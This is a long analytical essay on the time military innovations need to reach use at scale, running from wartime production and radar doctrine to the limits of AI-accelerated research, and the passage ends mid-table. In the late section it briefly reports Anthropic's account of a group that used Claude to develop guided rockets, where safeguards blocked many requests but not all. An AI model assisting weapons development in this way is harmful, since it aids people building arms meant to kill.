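If the first aircraft takes 10,000 hours, the second takes 8,000, the fourth 6,400 and the thousandth about 1,080, or 11 per cent of the first. Most of the saving comes early. After the thousandth aircraft, the factory has to build another thousand to cut the hours per aircraft by a further 20 per cent.

Many products improve more slowly than this. *The International Linear Collider Technical Design Report* (2013) projected that the cost of components for a large particle accelerator would fall by only 5 to 15 per cent with each doubling of the number made. At 5 per cent, the thousandth unit would still cost 60 per cent as much as the first.

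It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from experience, because costs might have fallen anyway as better machines and methods spread. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied American production of more than 500 military products during the Second World War, when battlefield needs largely determined what factories made. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time. Larger government orders can therefore speed up only the part that comes from experience.

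How quickly factories improve depends partly on demand. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) examined monthly records from American aircraft plants in the Second World War. When demand for a plant's aircraft rose by one per cent, its productivity rose by about a third of one per cent. The gains were largest in plants already working near capacity, where managers had the most reason to adopt assembly lines, send work to subcontractors and reduce absenteeism.

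### How much capacity matters

A simple calculation shows how a factory's size affects the wait. Suppose a military wants 10,000 of a new weapon. The plant takes 18 months to build, and output then rises in a straight line for 12 months until it reaches R weapons a month. During those 12 months the plant averages half its full rate, so it makes 6R weapons. It makes the rest at the full rate. The total time in months is:

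18 + 12 + (10,000 − 6R) / R = 24 + 10,000 / R

| Full rate (weapons a month) | Months to make 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 124 |
| 200 | 74 |
| 500 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 34 |
| 5,000 | 25 |

(The formula does not apply to the last row, because that plant finishes the order before it reaches its full rate.)

Suppose a weapon takes four years to design, and a plant then builds 10,000 of them at 100 a month, which takes 100 months. Halving the design time would complete the order 24 months sooner. Doubling the plant's capacity would save 50 months, and a plant ten times as large would save 90. Capacity therefore matters much more than design speed when the order is large compared with the plant's monthly output.

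Once the plant is big enough, a faster design would help more than extra capacity. Going from 1,000 weapons a month to 2,000 would save only about five months, and no amount of capacity removes the 18 months of construction.

The calculation probably makes large plants look better than they are, because it uses the same construction time for plants of every size. A plant ten times as large needs far more machines, workers and materials, and a shortage of any of these could delay it. Allowing 12 months to reach full output is also optimistic for a complicated weapon, since Ford took longer at Willow Run.

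### Willow Run

Ford broke ground on Willow Run, its plant for building B-24 bombers, on 18 April 1941, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. Consolidated Aircraft, which had designed the B-24, was already building it, and Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, said Willow Run would produce one every hour.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| April 1941 | Ground-breaking |
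| September 1942 | First complete bomber |
| End of 1942 | 56 complete bombers so far |
| January 1943 | 37 in the month |
| April 1944 | 453 in the month |
| June 1945 | Production ends |

The Willow Run plant took about 17 months to produce its first complete bomber and another 19 months to reach its peak. SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* gives the figures for 1942 and January 1943, and The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum history of the factory, gives the peak. Some histories put output in April 1944 at 428 bombers.

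By 1943 critics were calling Ford's Willow Run bomber plant "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into waste in war production, visited twice. Ford's managers blamed the plant's problems on constant changes to the B-24, which forced them to make expensive alterations to the assembly line. Many of the first bombers were out of date when they left the factory, and the Army used them mostly for training.

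According to Ilzetzki, the Army bought standard aircraft from manufacturers and then altered them at separate modification centres. This let factories keep their designs stable while the Army still made the changes crews needed.

Ford also struggled to keep workers. The plant was nearly an hour's drive from Detroit, and the government was rationing petrol and tyres. In one month Ford hired 2,900 people and lost 3,100. The government eventually built housing for more than 15,000 people nearby, and by the end of 1943 the plant had more than 42,000 workers, according to Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant*.

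Ford's experience with cars only partly helped it build the B-24 bomber. Its engineers saved time by replacing some riveted parts with cast ones, and they used hard steel dies where aircraft makers preferred soft metal. But the plane had more than 300,000 rivets, and Ford's staff found it hard to adapt car-making methods to something so complicated.

Willow Run made 8,685 bombers in all, including 1,893 kits for other factories to assemble. In September 1944 Ford was planning to make 650 a month, but the government cut its orders sharply because it now wanted B-29s.

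### Artillery shells since 2022

American shells pass through several factories. Two plants in Pennsylvania forge steel from Ohio into hollow shell bodies, and a plant in Iowa fills them with explosive, according to the U.S. Army's *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production*. Plants in Virginia and Tennessee make most of the propellant and charges.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the U.S. Army decided to raise production from about 14,000 artillery shells a month to 100,000 by October 2025. In June 2025 it reported making 40,000 a month and expected to miss the deadline by only a few months, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). But the Pentagon's inspector general found a rate of 36,000 a month in March 2026. Either output had fallen or the two figures measure different things.

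The main shortage was of shell bodies. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the inspector general's figures for each plant:

| Plant | Monthly target | Monthly rate, March 2026 | Stated cause of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 | Problems upgrading equipment |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 | – |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 | None given |
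| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 | Unproven equipment and process |

The four plants together made about 46,000 shell bodies a month, more than the 36,000 finished shells. The 36,000 figure may leave out Canadian production, since it equals the output of the two Pennsylvania plants.

The Army had hoped to save time at Mesquite. General Dynamics, which runs the plant, proposed buying machines from the Turkish company Repkon that were available immediately but were meant for an older type of shell. The Army ordered three production lines without requiring proof that they could make the newer type, according to ProPublica, which interviewed 36 current and former employees of the company and the government. General Dynamics disputes ProPublica's account.

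The plant opened in May 2024, a month after it missed a scheduled first article test. Former workers told ProPublica that robots caught fire and that they had to hit the presses with sledgehammers to keep them working. The Army stopped work on two of the three lines in August 2025. By then it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and the plant had not made one usable shell. In June 2026 General Dynamics agreed to invest $200 million of its own money and replace the Turkish equipment, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026).

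Meanwhile, the Army has been expanding the plants that fill the shells, which Altman reports should be able to handle 140,000 a month by December 2027. The three working plants that make shell bodies will produce only 71,000 a month even if they all meet their targets, so the filling plants could soon have about twice as much capacity as they can use. The Army plans to get another 20,000 bodies a month from Mesquite and 9,000 from new suppliers, but it does not expect the new suppliers to be ready until December 2028.

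The guns could also run short. In October 2026 the Army was looking for more manufacturers of howitzer barrels because the government's only plant might not keep up with demand (Peck, 2026, *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand*).

European governments had similar trouble. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but it delivered only about half by the deadline. Some of those came from existing stocks, so European factories had produced even fewer. Germany's Rheinmetall later did better, opening a new shell plant at Unterlüß in August 2025, about 18 months after breaking ground. The company planned to increase output in stages to 350,000 shells a year by 2027.

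### Interceptors and rocket motors

Interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles and aircraft, are much harder to make than shells. In 2026 Lockheed Martin could make roughly 600 PAC-3 MSE interceptors a year for the Patriot air-defence system. The Pentagon wants 2,000 a year by 2030. It also wants to increase capacity for THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, from 96 a year to 400. CSIS, which gives these figures, reports that the Pentagon signed the main contracts for both expansions only in June and July 2026, so they have had little time to affect output.

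For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for money to buy 3,203 PAC-3 MSEs, more than five times what Lockheed could make in a year. Even if Congress pays for all of them, Lockheed won't be able to build most of them until it expands the factory.

Almost all major American missiles need solid rocket motors, which burn a solid block of fuel. The number of American suppliers fell from six to two between 2000 and 2015, according to ISS Tracker's *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck*. Problems with fuel ingredients, nozzles, inspection or skilled staff can delay several missiles at once, according to a study the article draws on. One of the study's sponsors buys motors and two make them, so all three would gain from more government spending on them, but the drop in suppliers is a matter of record.

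L3Harris, which owns one of the two older suppliers of rocket motors, has promised more than $1 billion to expand a site in Virginia, and new companies are entering the business. No single measure of motor output works well, because motors range from small ones for shoulder-fired missiles to large ones for interceptors.

The Pentagon is also trying to avoid these limits by buying weapons that are easier to make. In May 2026 it signed an agreement that covers a cheap cruise missile made by Anduril, and it expects the first 1,000 in 2027. A Tomahawk cruise missile takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. If Anduril delivers on time, that will be good evidence that designers can shorten production by choosing simpler parts, much as Ukraine's drone makers did.

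### Would steady orders remove most of the delay?

Many people in the defence industry blame slow production on unpredictable orders. The defence analyst Mark Cancian told Federal News Network (2026) that the Pentagon expected short regional wars after the Cold War, so it kept small stocks and arranged for factories to run efficiently at peacetime rates. The Air Force's missile budget rose from $2.2 billion in 2021 to $6 billion in 2024, then fell to $3.7 billion in 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Plans Major Boost in Spending and Research on Mass-Producing Munitions*. A company that built a factory to meet 2024 demand could have had much of it idle by 2026.

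Companies seem to invest more when they expect long-term orders. CSIS found that listed companies with new multi-year agreements spent 31 per cent more on buildings and equipment in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, although for some the total includes spending on their civilian business.

Steady orders could also save a lot of time by keeping a factory open before a war. In the calculation above, a plant already able to make 1,000 weapons a month would need only 10 months to make 10,000, instead of 34. But peacetime orders rarely justify a plant that large, so the government would have to pay for capacity it did not normally use, and it could easily pay for the wrong kind. GAO's *DOD Munitions*, published in November 2026, found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking production to its needs, and that the Army had expanded shell production without basing the increase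 on the total number of shells the Pentagon required.

The equipment at Mesquite didn't work and the upgrades at Scranton ran into trouble, so money and firm contracts were not enough at either site. Lockheed now has a contract worth up to $58.6 billion to triple its production of PAC-3 MSEs, but it isn't scheduled to reach that rate until 2030, according to CSIS.

The Second World War also fits poorly with the argument for steady orders. Orders surged and shifted with military strategy, yet Ilzetzki found that productivity rose most in the plants under the greatest strain. But manufacturers took less risk than they do today, because most aircraft contracts repaid their costs and added a fixed fee. A company may care more about getting its money back than about orders staying the same from year to year.

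Steady orders and payment for spare capacity would probably remove most of the production delay for weapons that factories already make. They would help a newly invented weapon less, because no one can order it before it exists. A new weapon would benefit from healthy suppliers of common parts such as rocket motors, but it would still need its own tools, tests and trained workers.

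## Why do training and doctrine take so long?

The US Navy received its first production radar sets in May 1940 but did not publish full instructions for using radar information in battle until mid-1943. In between, it had to train thousands of operators and learn, partly from battles it lost, who on a ship should interpret the radar data.

Training and doctrine cause three separate delays. Individuals have to learn their jobs, units have to practise working together, and commanders have to decide how to use the weapon and who controls it. A school can often teach individuals in weeks or months, but decisions about use and control can take years because commanders may not discover what they need to decide until they have used the weapon in battle.

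### Training individuals

An American fighter pilot typically trains for about two years before joining a squadron. The first year or so covers basic military flying. A shorter course in fighter tactics follows, then six months or more on the aircraft the pilot will fly in combat. Ukrainian schools, by contrast, typically teach a beginner to fly a small attack drone in about a month, though courses vary and operators learn much of the job at the front.

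The full two years of pilot training add to a new aircraft's lead time only if the air force needs more pilots than it has. An experienced pilot can usually switch to a new fighter in a few months. Germany cut this to a few weeks or less for the Me 262, with poor results.

A shortage of instructors can delay training more than the length of the course does. In September 1941 the US Navy estimated that it would need more than 10,000 radar operators and 2,000 technicians by mid-1942. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense study, the Navy expected to have fewer than half of them in time, even though it was sending men to a Canadian school.

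Suppose a navy starts with ten instructors, and each can teach four students in a three-month course. If every graduate goes to sea, the school produces 40 operators per course and needs more than 60 years to train 10,000. If every graduate stays to teach, the number of trained people grows fivefold with each course and passes 10,000 after 15 months, but no ship gets an operator in the first year. Real schools have to send some graduates to sea and keep others to teach.

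Practice also uses up scarce equipment. *Radar Contact!* (DeGering, 2018) describes the US Army Air Forces' six-week basic course for fighter controllers, which opened in June 1942. Many of the first students came from banks and the stock exchange and had only two weeks of military training.

A four-week course in night interception was much harder. Each student had to direct at least 50 practice interceptions with real aircraft, a minimum later raised to 100. Only 187 of the 486 students passed. Even at 50 each, those 187 had to direct more than 9,000 interceptions in total. By the end of 1943 the school was teaching day and night, seven days a week. The course closed in June 1944, after its night fighters had moved to California.

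### The warning at Pearl Harbor

By November 1941 the US Army had six mobile radar sets around the Hawaiian island of Oahu. In exercises that month they detected aircraft from a carrier 80 miles out. But spare parts were short, so most of the sets ran only from 4 a.m. to 7 a.m., when an attack seemed most likely.

On 7 December 1941 two privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, kept the radar set at Opana running past seven to practise. At 7:02 they detected a large group of aircraft close to the set's maximum range of 150 miles and reported it to the Army's information centre. Most of the staff there had gone to breakfast. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was a fighter pilot who had been there only once before. He knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California and told the operators not to worry. Lockard and Elliott tracked the aircraft until 7:40. The Japanese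 attack on Pearl Harbor began about 15 minutes later, nearly an hour after they first detected the aircraft.

Tyler's inexperience was only part of the problem. The centre had no fighter controllers or liaison officers on duty that morning. The Army had no equipment to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and had not set up approach lanes for friendly aircraft or a system for reporting their movements. Even if Tyler had passed the warning on, American fighters could not have taken off quickly because their state of alert was too low.

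The operators could do their jobs, but the organisation around them barely existed. Two officers had gone to the mainland to observe a warning centre, and returned to Hawaii to start building a similar system only three days before the attack. The RAF had worked out much of this organisation at Biggin Hill before it had radar stations to practise with. At the start of December 1941, the US Army Air Forces had just six squadrons for controlling fighters, all still organising themselves. By the end of the war, according to DeGering, the Army Air Forces had formed nearly 70.

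### Night battles off Guadalcanal

American marines landed on Guadalcanal in the Solomon Islands in August 1942, and by the end of November the US Navy had fought five major night battles in the surrounding waters. It had better radar than the Japanese and had it on more ships, but it suffered heavy losses.

U.S. Navy officers had trained for a different kind of battle. According to the Navy's own history, pre-war planners expected a decisive battle in daylight on the open sea. *Adaptation in Ambiguity* (Haley, 2026) points out that their war games had no rules for radar, because the Navy had no operational sets before 1940. The Japanese had practised fighting at night. Their lookouts were carefully trained and used special binoculars that let in more light.

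On the night of 8 August 1942, two American destroyers with radar were guarding the approaches to Savo Island, near Guadalcanal, but neither detected the Japanese cruisers heading for it. Japanese lookouts spotted one of the destroyers, and the cruisers passed undetected. In about 37 minutes they destroyed four heavy cruisers and killed more than 1,000 American and Australian sailors, according to Quantock (2002), in *Disaster at Savo Island, 1942*.

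Rear Admiral Norman Scott drilled his ships in night fighting for two weeks before the next battle, off Cape Esperance on 11 October. He had heard that the Japanese could detect transmissions from the SC radar, which was designed to find aircraft, so he ordered his flagship to leave its SC switched off. Haley finds no good evidence that they could. The flagship lacked the newer SG radar, which was better at finding ships, so Scott depended on reports from other ships.

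The SG set on the cruiser *Boise* detected the Japanese at about 11:38 p.m. Scott hesitated, because three of his own destroyers had fallen out of position during a turn and might have been the ships on the radar. At 11:46 the captain of the cruiser *Helena* radioed for permission to open fire. Scott thought the captain was asking him to acknowledge an earlier report and answered "Roger". The captain took this as permission and opened fire.

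The Americans surprised the Japanese and sank two ships, but they also hit two of their own destroyers. Scott later wrote that the "Roger" episode "shows our lack of training". The individual operators had found the enemy in time, but the ships did not work together well.

Two more battles followed in mid-November. Rear Admiral Daniel Callaghan had no time to drill his ships before the first, in which they lost formation and fought individually at close range. Callaghan and Scott were killed. Two nights later the battleship *Washington*, with a well-trained gunnery crew, sank the Japanese battleship *Kirishima*. But on 30 November Japanese torpedoes crippled a force of American cruisers off Tassafaronga. The American commander had only just taken over and did not know his captains well.

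*Guadalcanal Proved Experimentation Works* (Hone, 2017) identifies two main weaknesses. Commanders were supposed to write their own tactics and drill their ships in them, but in the rush of the campaign ships often joined a force just before it fought. Captains also had no good way to combine the many reports they received from radar, lookouts and radio, and had to make sense of them while fighting the ship.

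Historians disagree about how well the Navy learned from these battles. Hone argues that its admirals experimented constantly, and that trying different methods helped the fleet find good ones. *Cape Esperance*, a more critical article, says commanders repeated Scott's single-line formation without question until the third quarter of 1943, and that this contributed to the loss of more than a dozen ships. Hone's examples show that admirals tried other formations in November 1942, so "without question" is an overstatement. But several of these experiments failed badly, and the Navy took about a year to start winning night battles consistently.

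### The combat information centre

In November 1942 Admiral Nimitz ordered every ship in the Pacific Fleet to set up a centre to collect and assess information from all sources. He did not say how, so each crew devised its own arrangement and compared results with other crews.

One of the best methods came from the destroyer *Fletcher*, which had fought at the end of Callaghan's line. Its second-in-command, Joseph Wylie, had stood at the edge of the radar room, watched the displays and told the captain and weapons officers what was happening. Nimitz brought Wylie to Pearl Harbor to help make this standard practice. By late 1943 Wylie was running a school for captains and their crews in the combat zone.

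| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 1940 | First production radar set arrives |
| August 1942 | Defeat at Savo Island |
| November 1942 | Nimitz orders ships to set up information centres |
| January 1943 | The Navy names them combat information centres |
| June 1943 | The Pacific Fleet issues a common tactical manual |
| Mid-1943 | The Navy publishes its first full doctrine for the centres |
| August 1943 | Clear night victory at Vella Gulf |
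| November 1943 | Night victories at Empress Augusta Bay and Cape St. George |

The manual of June 1943 dealt with the other weakness by giving the whole fleet a common set of tactics, so that ships could join a new force at short notice without long instructions. It was written by a board that Nimitz had set up only that April.

The Navy still made serious mistakes after it had created the centres. In July 1943, in the Kula Gulf, American commanders assumed that Japanese ships had no radar, but the Japanese flagship did. Japanese destroyers detected the Americans first and sank the *Helena* with torpedoes. Later that year, after the victory at Cape St. George, Captain Arleigh Burke reported that his information centres had "performed admirably". It also helped that Burke had developed better destroyer tactics, more ships had good radar, and crews were correcting faults in their torpedoes.

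A combat information centre needed many people. *CIC (1945)*, a Navy magazine, shows 27 battle stations in a model cruiser's centre. The officer in charge of assessing the information needed tactical experience, so the job usually went to the ship's second-in-command, who rarely had time to learn the system fully. The other officers knew the equipment but often had little experience of battle. On the carrier *Wasp*, they included a college professor, a meat salesman and a lawyer.

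The Navy also had to find room for the centres. New ships came with purpose-built ones from the end of 1942, but older ships had to wait until their next overhaul, according to ETHW's *The Gilbert and Marshall Islands*.

The Navy took about three years and three months to get from its first production radar to the Battle of Vella Gulf. It learned much faster once it was fighting at night, in the year between Savo Island and Vella Gulf, but it lost many ships and thousands of lives in the process.

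### Why some forces change faster than others

The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich argued in *Cavalry to Computer* (The National Interest, 1994) that a military revolution needs all four of these elements: new technology, weapons that use it, new ways of fighting and new organisations. His clearest example is the fall of France in 1940. British and French armoured forces were roughly as large and as good as Germany's, but Germany had worked out how to combine tanks, aircraft and radios, had formed units to do it, and won in six weeks.

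American radar fits this pattern well, since the Navy had the technology and the sets two years before it had the organisation. But Krepinevich's argument is partly circular, because he defines a military revolution as a change that includes new organisations. It also doesn't predict how long a change will take. By his count, the move from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships took about 50 years, while nuclear weapons, missiles and the forces built around them took about 15. France lost in 1940 for other reasons too, such as sending its best mobile forces into Belgium while the main German attack came further south.

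In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether a force adopts an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much the force has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to change a lot, so few adopted them successfully. Suicide bombing was cheap, and newer armed groups took it up, but established ones such as the Provisional IRA mostly did not.

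Horowitz's theory helps explain why the US Air Force was slow to rely on laser-guided bombs, which were affordable but made pilots' skill at dive-bombing less important. The theory fits the combat information centre less well. The centre cost little compared with a ship but changed how captains ran their ships in battle, yet the Navy introduced it within about a year. Heavy losses and a direct order from Nimitz seem to have overcome the resistance the theory predicts. Horowitz also focuses more on which forces adopt an innovation than on how long they take.

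Technologies that change nearly everything a military does may take much longer. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) study general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many different uses and work best when other technologies change to fit them. Their main example is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, but much more once they rebuilt their workshops so that each machine had its own motor.

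Armed forces went through a similar process, taking decades after practical generators appeared in the 1870s to adopt electric searchlights, radios, submarine motors and gun controls. The benefits also depended on civilian industry. Russia pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904, but it had too few electrical firms and engineers to keep up with Britain. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

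Ding and Dafoe expect AI to spread through armed forces just as slowly. Their evidence comes mainly from one technology and concerns how whole militaries transform, not how a single weapon arrives. A single weapon can arrive quickly even if the technology behind it took a long time to mature. Ukraine's attack drones spread within about two years, but they relied on parts that civilian industry had spent decades developing.

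### Does it take a generation of officers?

The political scientist Stephen Rosen argued that major peacetime innovation depends on promoting officers who practise a new way of fighting. Senior officers who believe in it have to create careers for these younger officers and protect them until those officers are senior enough to run the service, which can take decades. Rosen thought major innovation was even harder in wartime, because a force under pressure has little time to rethink what it does.

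American naval aviation gives him some support. In 1926 Congress required carrier captains to be trained in aviation, which gave pilots a route to senior command. But the Navy also retrained some older officers rather than wait for all its young pilots to gain seniority. Ernest King, a captain who had served in destroyers and submarines, took up aviation at 48 and commanded the carrier *Lexington* four years later. In 1942 he was in charge of the whole Navy. A service can save perhaps 15 or 20 years by retraining some of its senior officers, if they are willing.

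Ukraine is a stronger challenge to Rosen's argument. In Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), the Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko writes that Ukraine created a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in February 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion. Small units and volunteers developed the tactics, and the armed forces then adopted the ones that worked. Zhuiko concludes that Rosen correctly described older, slower militaries but that the limits he described no longer apply.

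Zhuiko is right about the speed, but Ukraine's experience also supports Rosen's point that promotion matters. Robert Brovdi, a businessman before the invasion, built a drone unit that became a model for the others, and by 2025 he commanded the entire branch. His rise took three years instead of twenty. It probably helped that drones were cheap and the army was short of shells, so few officers had reason to oppose them. An air force that had to give up crewed fighters might resist much longer.

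Wartime learning may also depend on peacetime habits. Hone traces the US Navy's willingness to experiment in 1942 to the war games that the Naval War College made central to its teaching in the 1890s, and to large fleet exercises between the world wars. This is plausible, but losing ships may also have pushed the Navy to experiment, and the two influences are hard to separate.

### Simulators, automated weapons and planning aids

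Simulators can already replace much individual training. Experienced airline pilots can learn a new type of airliner entirely in a simulator, then make their first flights in the real aircraft with passengers on board and an instructor beside them. The F-35 fighter has no two-seat version, so its pilots train in simulators before flying it alone. A good simulator in 1943 could have given the Army's night controllers their thousands of practice interceptions without using aircraft. It could also have let more students train at once, which might have raised the low pass rate.

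A simulator has to copy what people already understand. Engineers can build one for a new aircraft before it flies, but pilots will learn mistakes from it if the aircraft or the enemy behaves differently from what the engineers expected.

Automated weapons can remove the need for a skill. Gunners with proximity fuzes no longer had to set timers, and crews with satellite-guided bombs no longer had to aim a laser. A drone that steers itself for the last few hundred metres could make its operator's job easier too.

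A weapon that is easier for individuals to learn sometimes requires more training for units, which takes up some of the time saved. According to The National Interest, a musketeer needed little training compared with an archer, who took years to become competent. But muskets were slow to reload, and in the 1590s the Dutch solved this by arranging their men in long lines that took turns firing, which required a lot of drill. A force with thousands of automated drones might likewise need few pilots but many exercises to keep the drones from attacking its own troops or getting in the way of its aircraft.

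Planning aids could help most with the problem the Navy faced off Guadalcanal, where there was too much information for one person to combine. Ukraine's Delta system puts satellite images, drone video and reports from troops on one map. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukrainian forces can now often strike a target within minutes of detecting it. A similar display could have shown Scott where his missing destroyers were. At Pearl Harbor, software that compared the radar track with the B-17s' flight plan might have raised doubts about Tyler's explanation, but only if someone had entered the flight plan. The duty officer would also have needed authority to order an alert.

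AI could also test doctrine by playing thousands of simulated battles. This might have exposed the danger of sending untrained groups of ships into action together. It would have been less useful where the Americans were wrong about the facts. They did not know how far Japanese torpedoes could travel, and Scott believed that the Japanese could detect his flagship's radar. In a simulation with the same errors, keeping the radar off and the cruisers within torpedo range could have looked like the best tactic.

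Decisions about who controls a weapon are probably the hardest to speed up, because they take authority away from someone. Germany took until 1944 to unite its air defences under one headquarters. Better software might have shown earlier how much harm this delay was causing, but a senior commander would still have had to overrule the organisations that wanted to keep control.

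## How much of the delay could AI-driven research remove?

If AI had made research ten times faster, the jet fighter, the atomic bomb and the laser-guided bomb would each still have taken more than four years to go from demonstration to use at scale. Radar might have taken as little as a year and a half or less, or as long as nearly four years. These are rough estimates, and they depend heavily on how much of each project counts as research. Saving more time would require AI to speed up testing, production and training too.

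### The claim and the reply

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human scientists, to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. He imagines an army going from horses and rifles to modern tanks in a couple of years, then to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. Once AI can run robots well, he expects robot factories to multiply until they can make "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". He concedes that "many frictions" could slow this down, but thinks militaries without superintelligence would still be hopelessly outclassed within years.

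His main historical example is the Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years helped the American-led coalition destroy more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. The Gulf War is good evidence for the value of better weapons used by trained units, but weaker evidence for the value of a lead in research, because American crews had first dropped laser-guided bombs in combat 23 years earlier.

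Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". They compare a country with a monopoly on it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they class securing supply chains and reorganising armed forces as "wicked" problems, which have no clear solution, unlike the "tame" technical problem of designing military drones.

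Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, replies in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He accepts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could invent new weapons extremely quickly. But he argues that laboratories, test ranges, factories and links to troops in combat would then be scarcer than skilled thinking, and a country short of them would have brilliant designs it could not build. He also points out that general-purpose robots are still clumsy at much of the work of making weapons.

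Lavelle and Aschenbrenner agree about the speed of research. They differ mainly on how soon machines could take over the physical work. Aschenbrenner assumes this will follow, while Lavelle treats it as the main obstacle.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, doubts that new weapons would bring easy victories even once fielded. Enemies would concentrate on destroying whatever gave an army its advantage, so the army would constantly have to replace its best equipment, and the rate of resupply would limit what it could do. Michael Horowitz, whose theory of military innovation appears in the previous section, points out in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that a breakthrough by a company is not the same as adoption by a government. He worries that American companies will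 lead in AI while China puts it to military use sooner.

### What AI research had achieved by late 2026

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI systems had produced original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The models were also good enough at hacking that the US government briefly put export controls on one of them.

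AI has already sped up parts of the natural sciences. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos paper, estimates that at the earlier rate of progress, scientists would not have predicted protein structures as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold does until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations. AI also identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken about 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year.

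These successes came in fields where answers were easy to check or data was plentiful. Generous and his two colleagues expect AI to do well on military problems of the same kind, such as code-breaking, finding submarines and designing shaped charges, which are explosives that pierce armour. An AI system can fail thousands of times on such a problem if each attempt is easy to check. A new alloy for a turbine blade is harder to check, because someone has to make it and run it hot for many hours. In November 2025 the three knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

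*Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report by the AI company Anthropic about a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects. The group used Anthropic's Claude in place of software engineers, with one copy writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic had no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service. Although AI had replaced the programmers, the group still had to build and fire a rocket to learn that something was wrong.

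### The four cases side by side

The table uses the British programmes for radar and the jet, and the laser-guided bomb for precision-guided munitions.

| Milestone | Radar | Jet fighter | Atomic bomb | Laser-guided bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | February 1935 | January 1930 | February 1940 | 1958 |
| Demonstration | February 1935 | April 1937 | December 1942 | By 1965 |
| Prototype | August 1936 | 1943 | July 1945 | 1966 |
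| Design freeze | No single date | July 1944 | March 1945 | No single date |
| First operational unit | Autumn 1938 | July 1944 | August 1945 | 1968 |
| Fielded at scale | September 1939 (18 stations) | About 1950 (most front-line fighters) | About 1950 (299 bombs) | 1972 (10,500 bombs in a year) |
| **Demonstration to first unit** | **About 3½ years** | **7¼ years** | **2 years 8 months** | **About 3 years** |
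| **Demonstration to scale** | **About 4½ years** | **About 13 years** | **About 7½ years** | **About 7 years** |

For both the atomic bomb and the laser-guided bomb, more than half of the time it took to reach scale came after the first military unit had the weapon. Engineers had solved the central technical problems by then. Some of this time reflects weak demand, since the United States was at peace after 1945 and stopped bombing North Vietnam from 1968 to 1972.

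### A formula for the time saved

Suppose that a weapon takes a total time T, that research makes up a share r of it, and that AI makes the research s times faster. If nothing else changes, the new time is:

T × ((1 − r) + r/s)

Suppose a weapon takes 60 months, of which research takes 40 per cent, or 24 months. If AI makes the research ten times faster, those 24 months shrink to 2.4 and the total falls to about 38 months. The other 36 months remain however fast the research becomes. Doubling the speed of research would save 12 months, half of the possible saving, while going from ten times faster to a hundred times faster would save only about two more months. Computer scientists use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to work out how much they gain by speeding up one part of a program.

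Choosing r is the hard part. The low estimates count only the months when a project seems to have been waiting for engineers to solve a problem. The high estimates count every month of research, testing and trials, even if builders were working at the same time.

- **Radar:** The low figure is 10 months, from the Daventry test to the Treasury's money for five stations. The high figure, 42 months, adds the eight months until the first station worked and the two years of interception trials that began at Biggin Hill.
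- **Jet fighter:** The low figure is 23 months, from the Air Ministry's first substantial funding in June 1939 to the first flight. The high figure is 87 months, from the first engine run to the design freeze.
- **Atomic bomb:** The low figure is 4 months, the delay in getting the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge to work. The high figure is 31 months, from the first chain reaction to the Trinity test.
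- **Laser-guided bomb:** The low figure is about 12 months, from the start of the programme to the first prototypes. The high figure is about 36 months, up to the first use in combat.

| Weapon | Actual time to scale (months) | r, low to high | Time with research ten times faster (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 55 | 0.18 to 0.76 | 46 to 17 |
| Jet fighter | 156 | 0.15 to 0.56 | 135 to 78 |
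| Atomic bomb | 90 | 0.04 to 0.34 | 86 to 62 |
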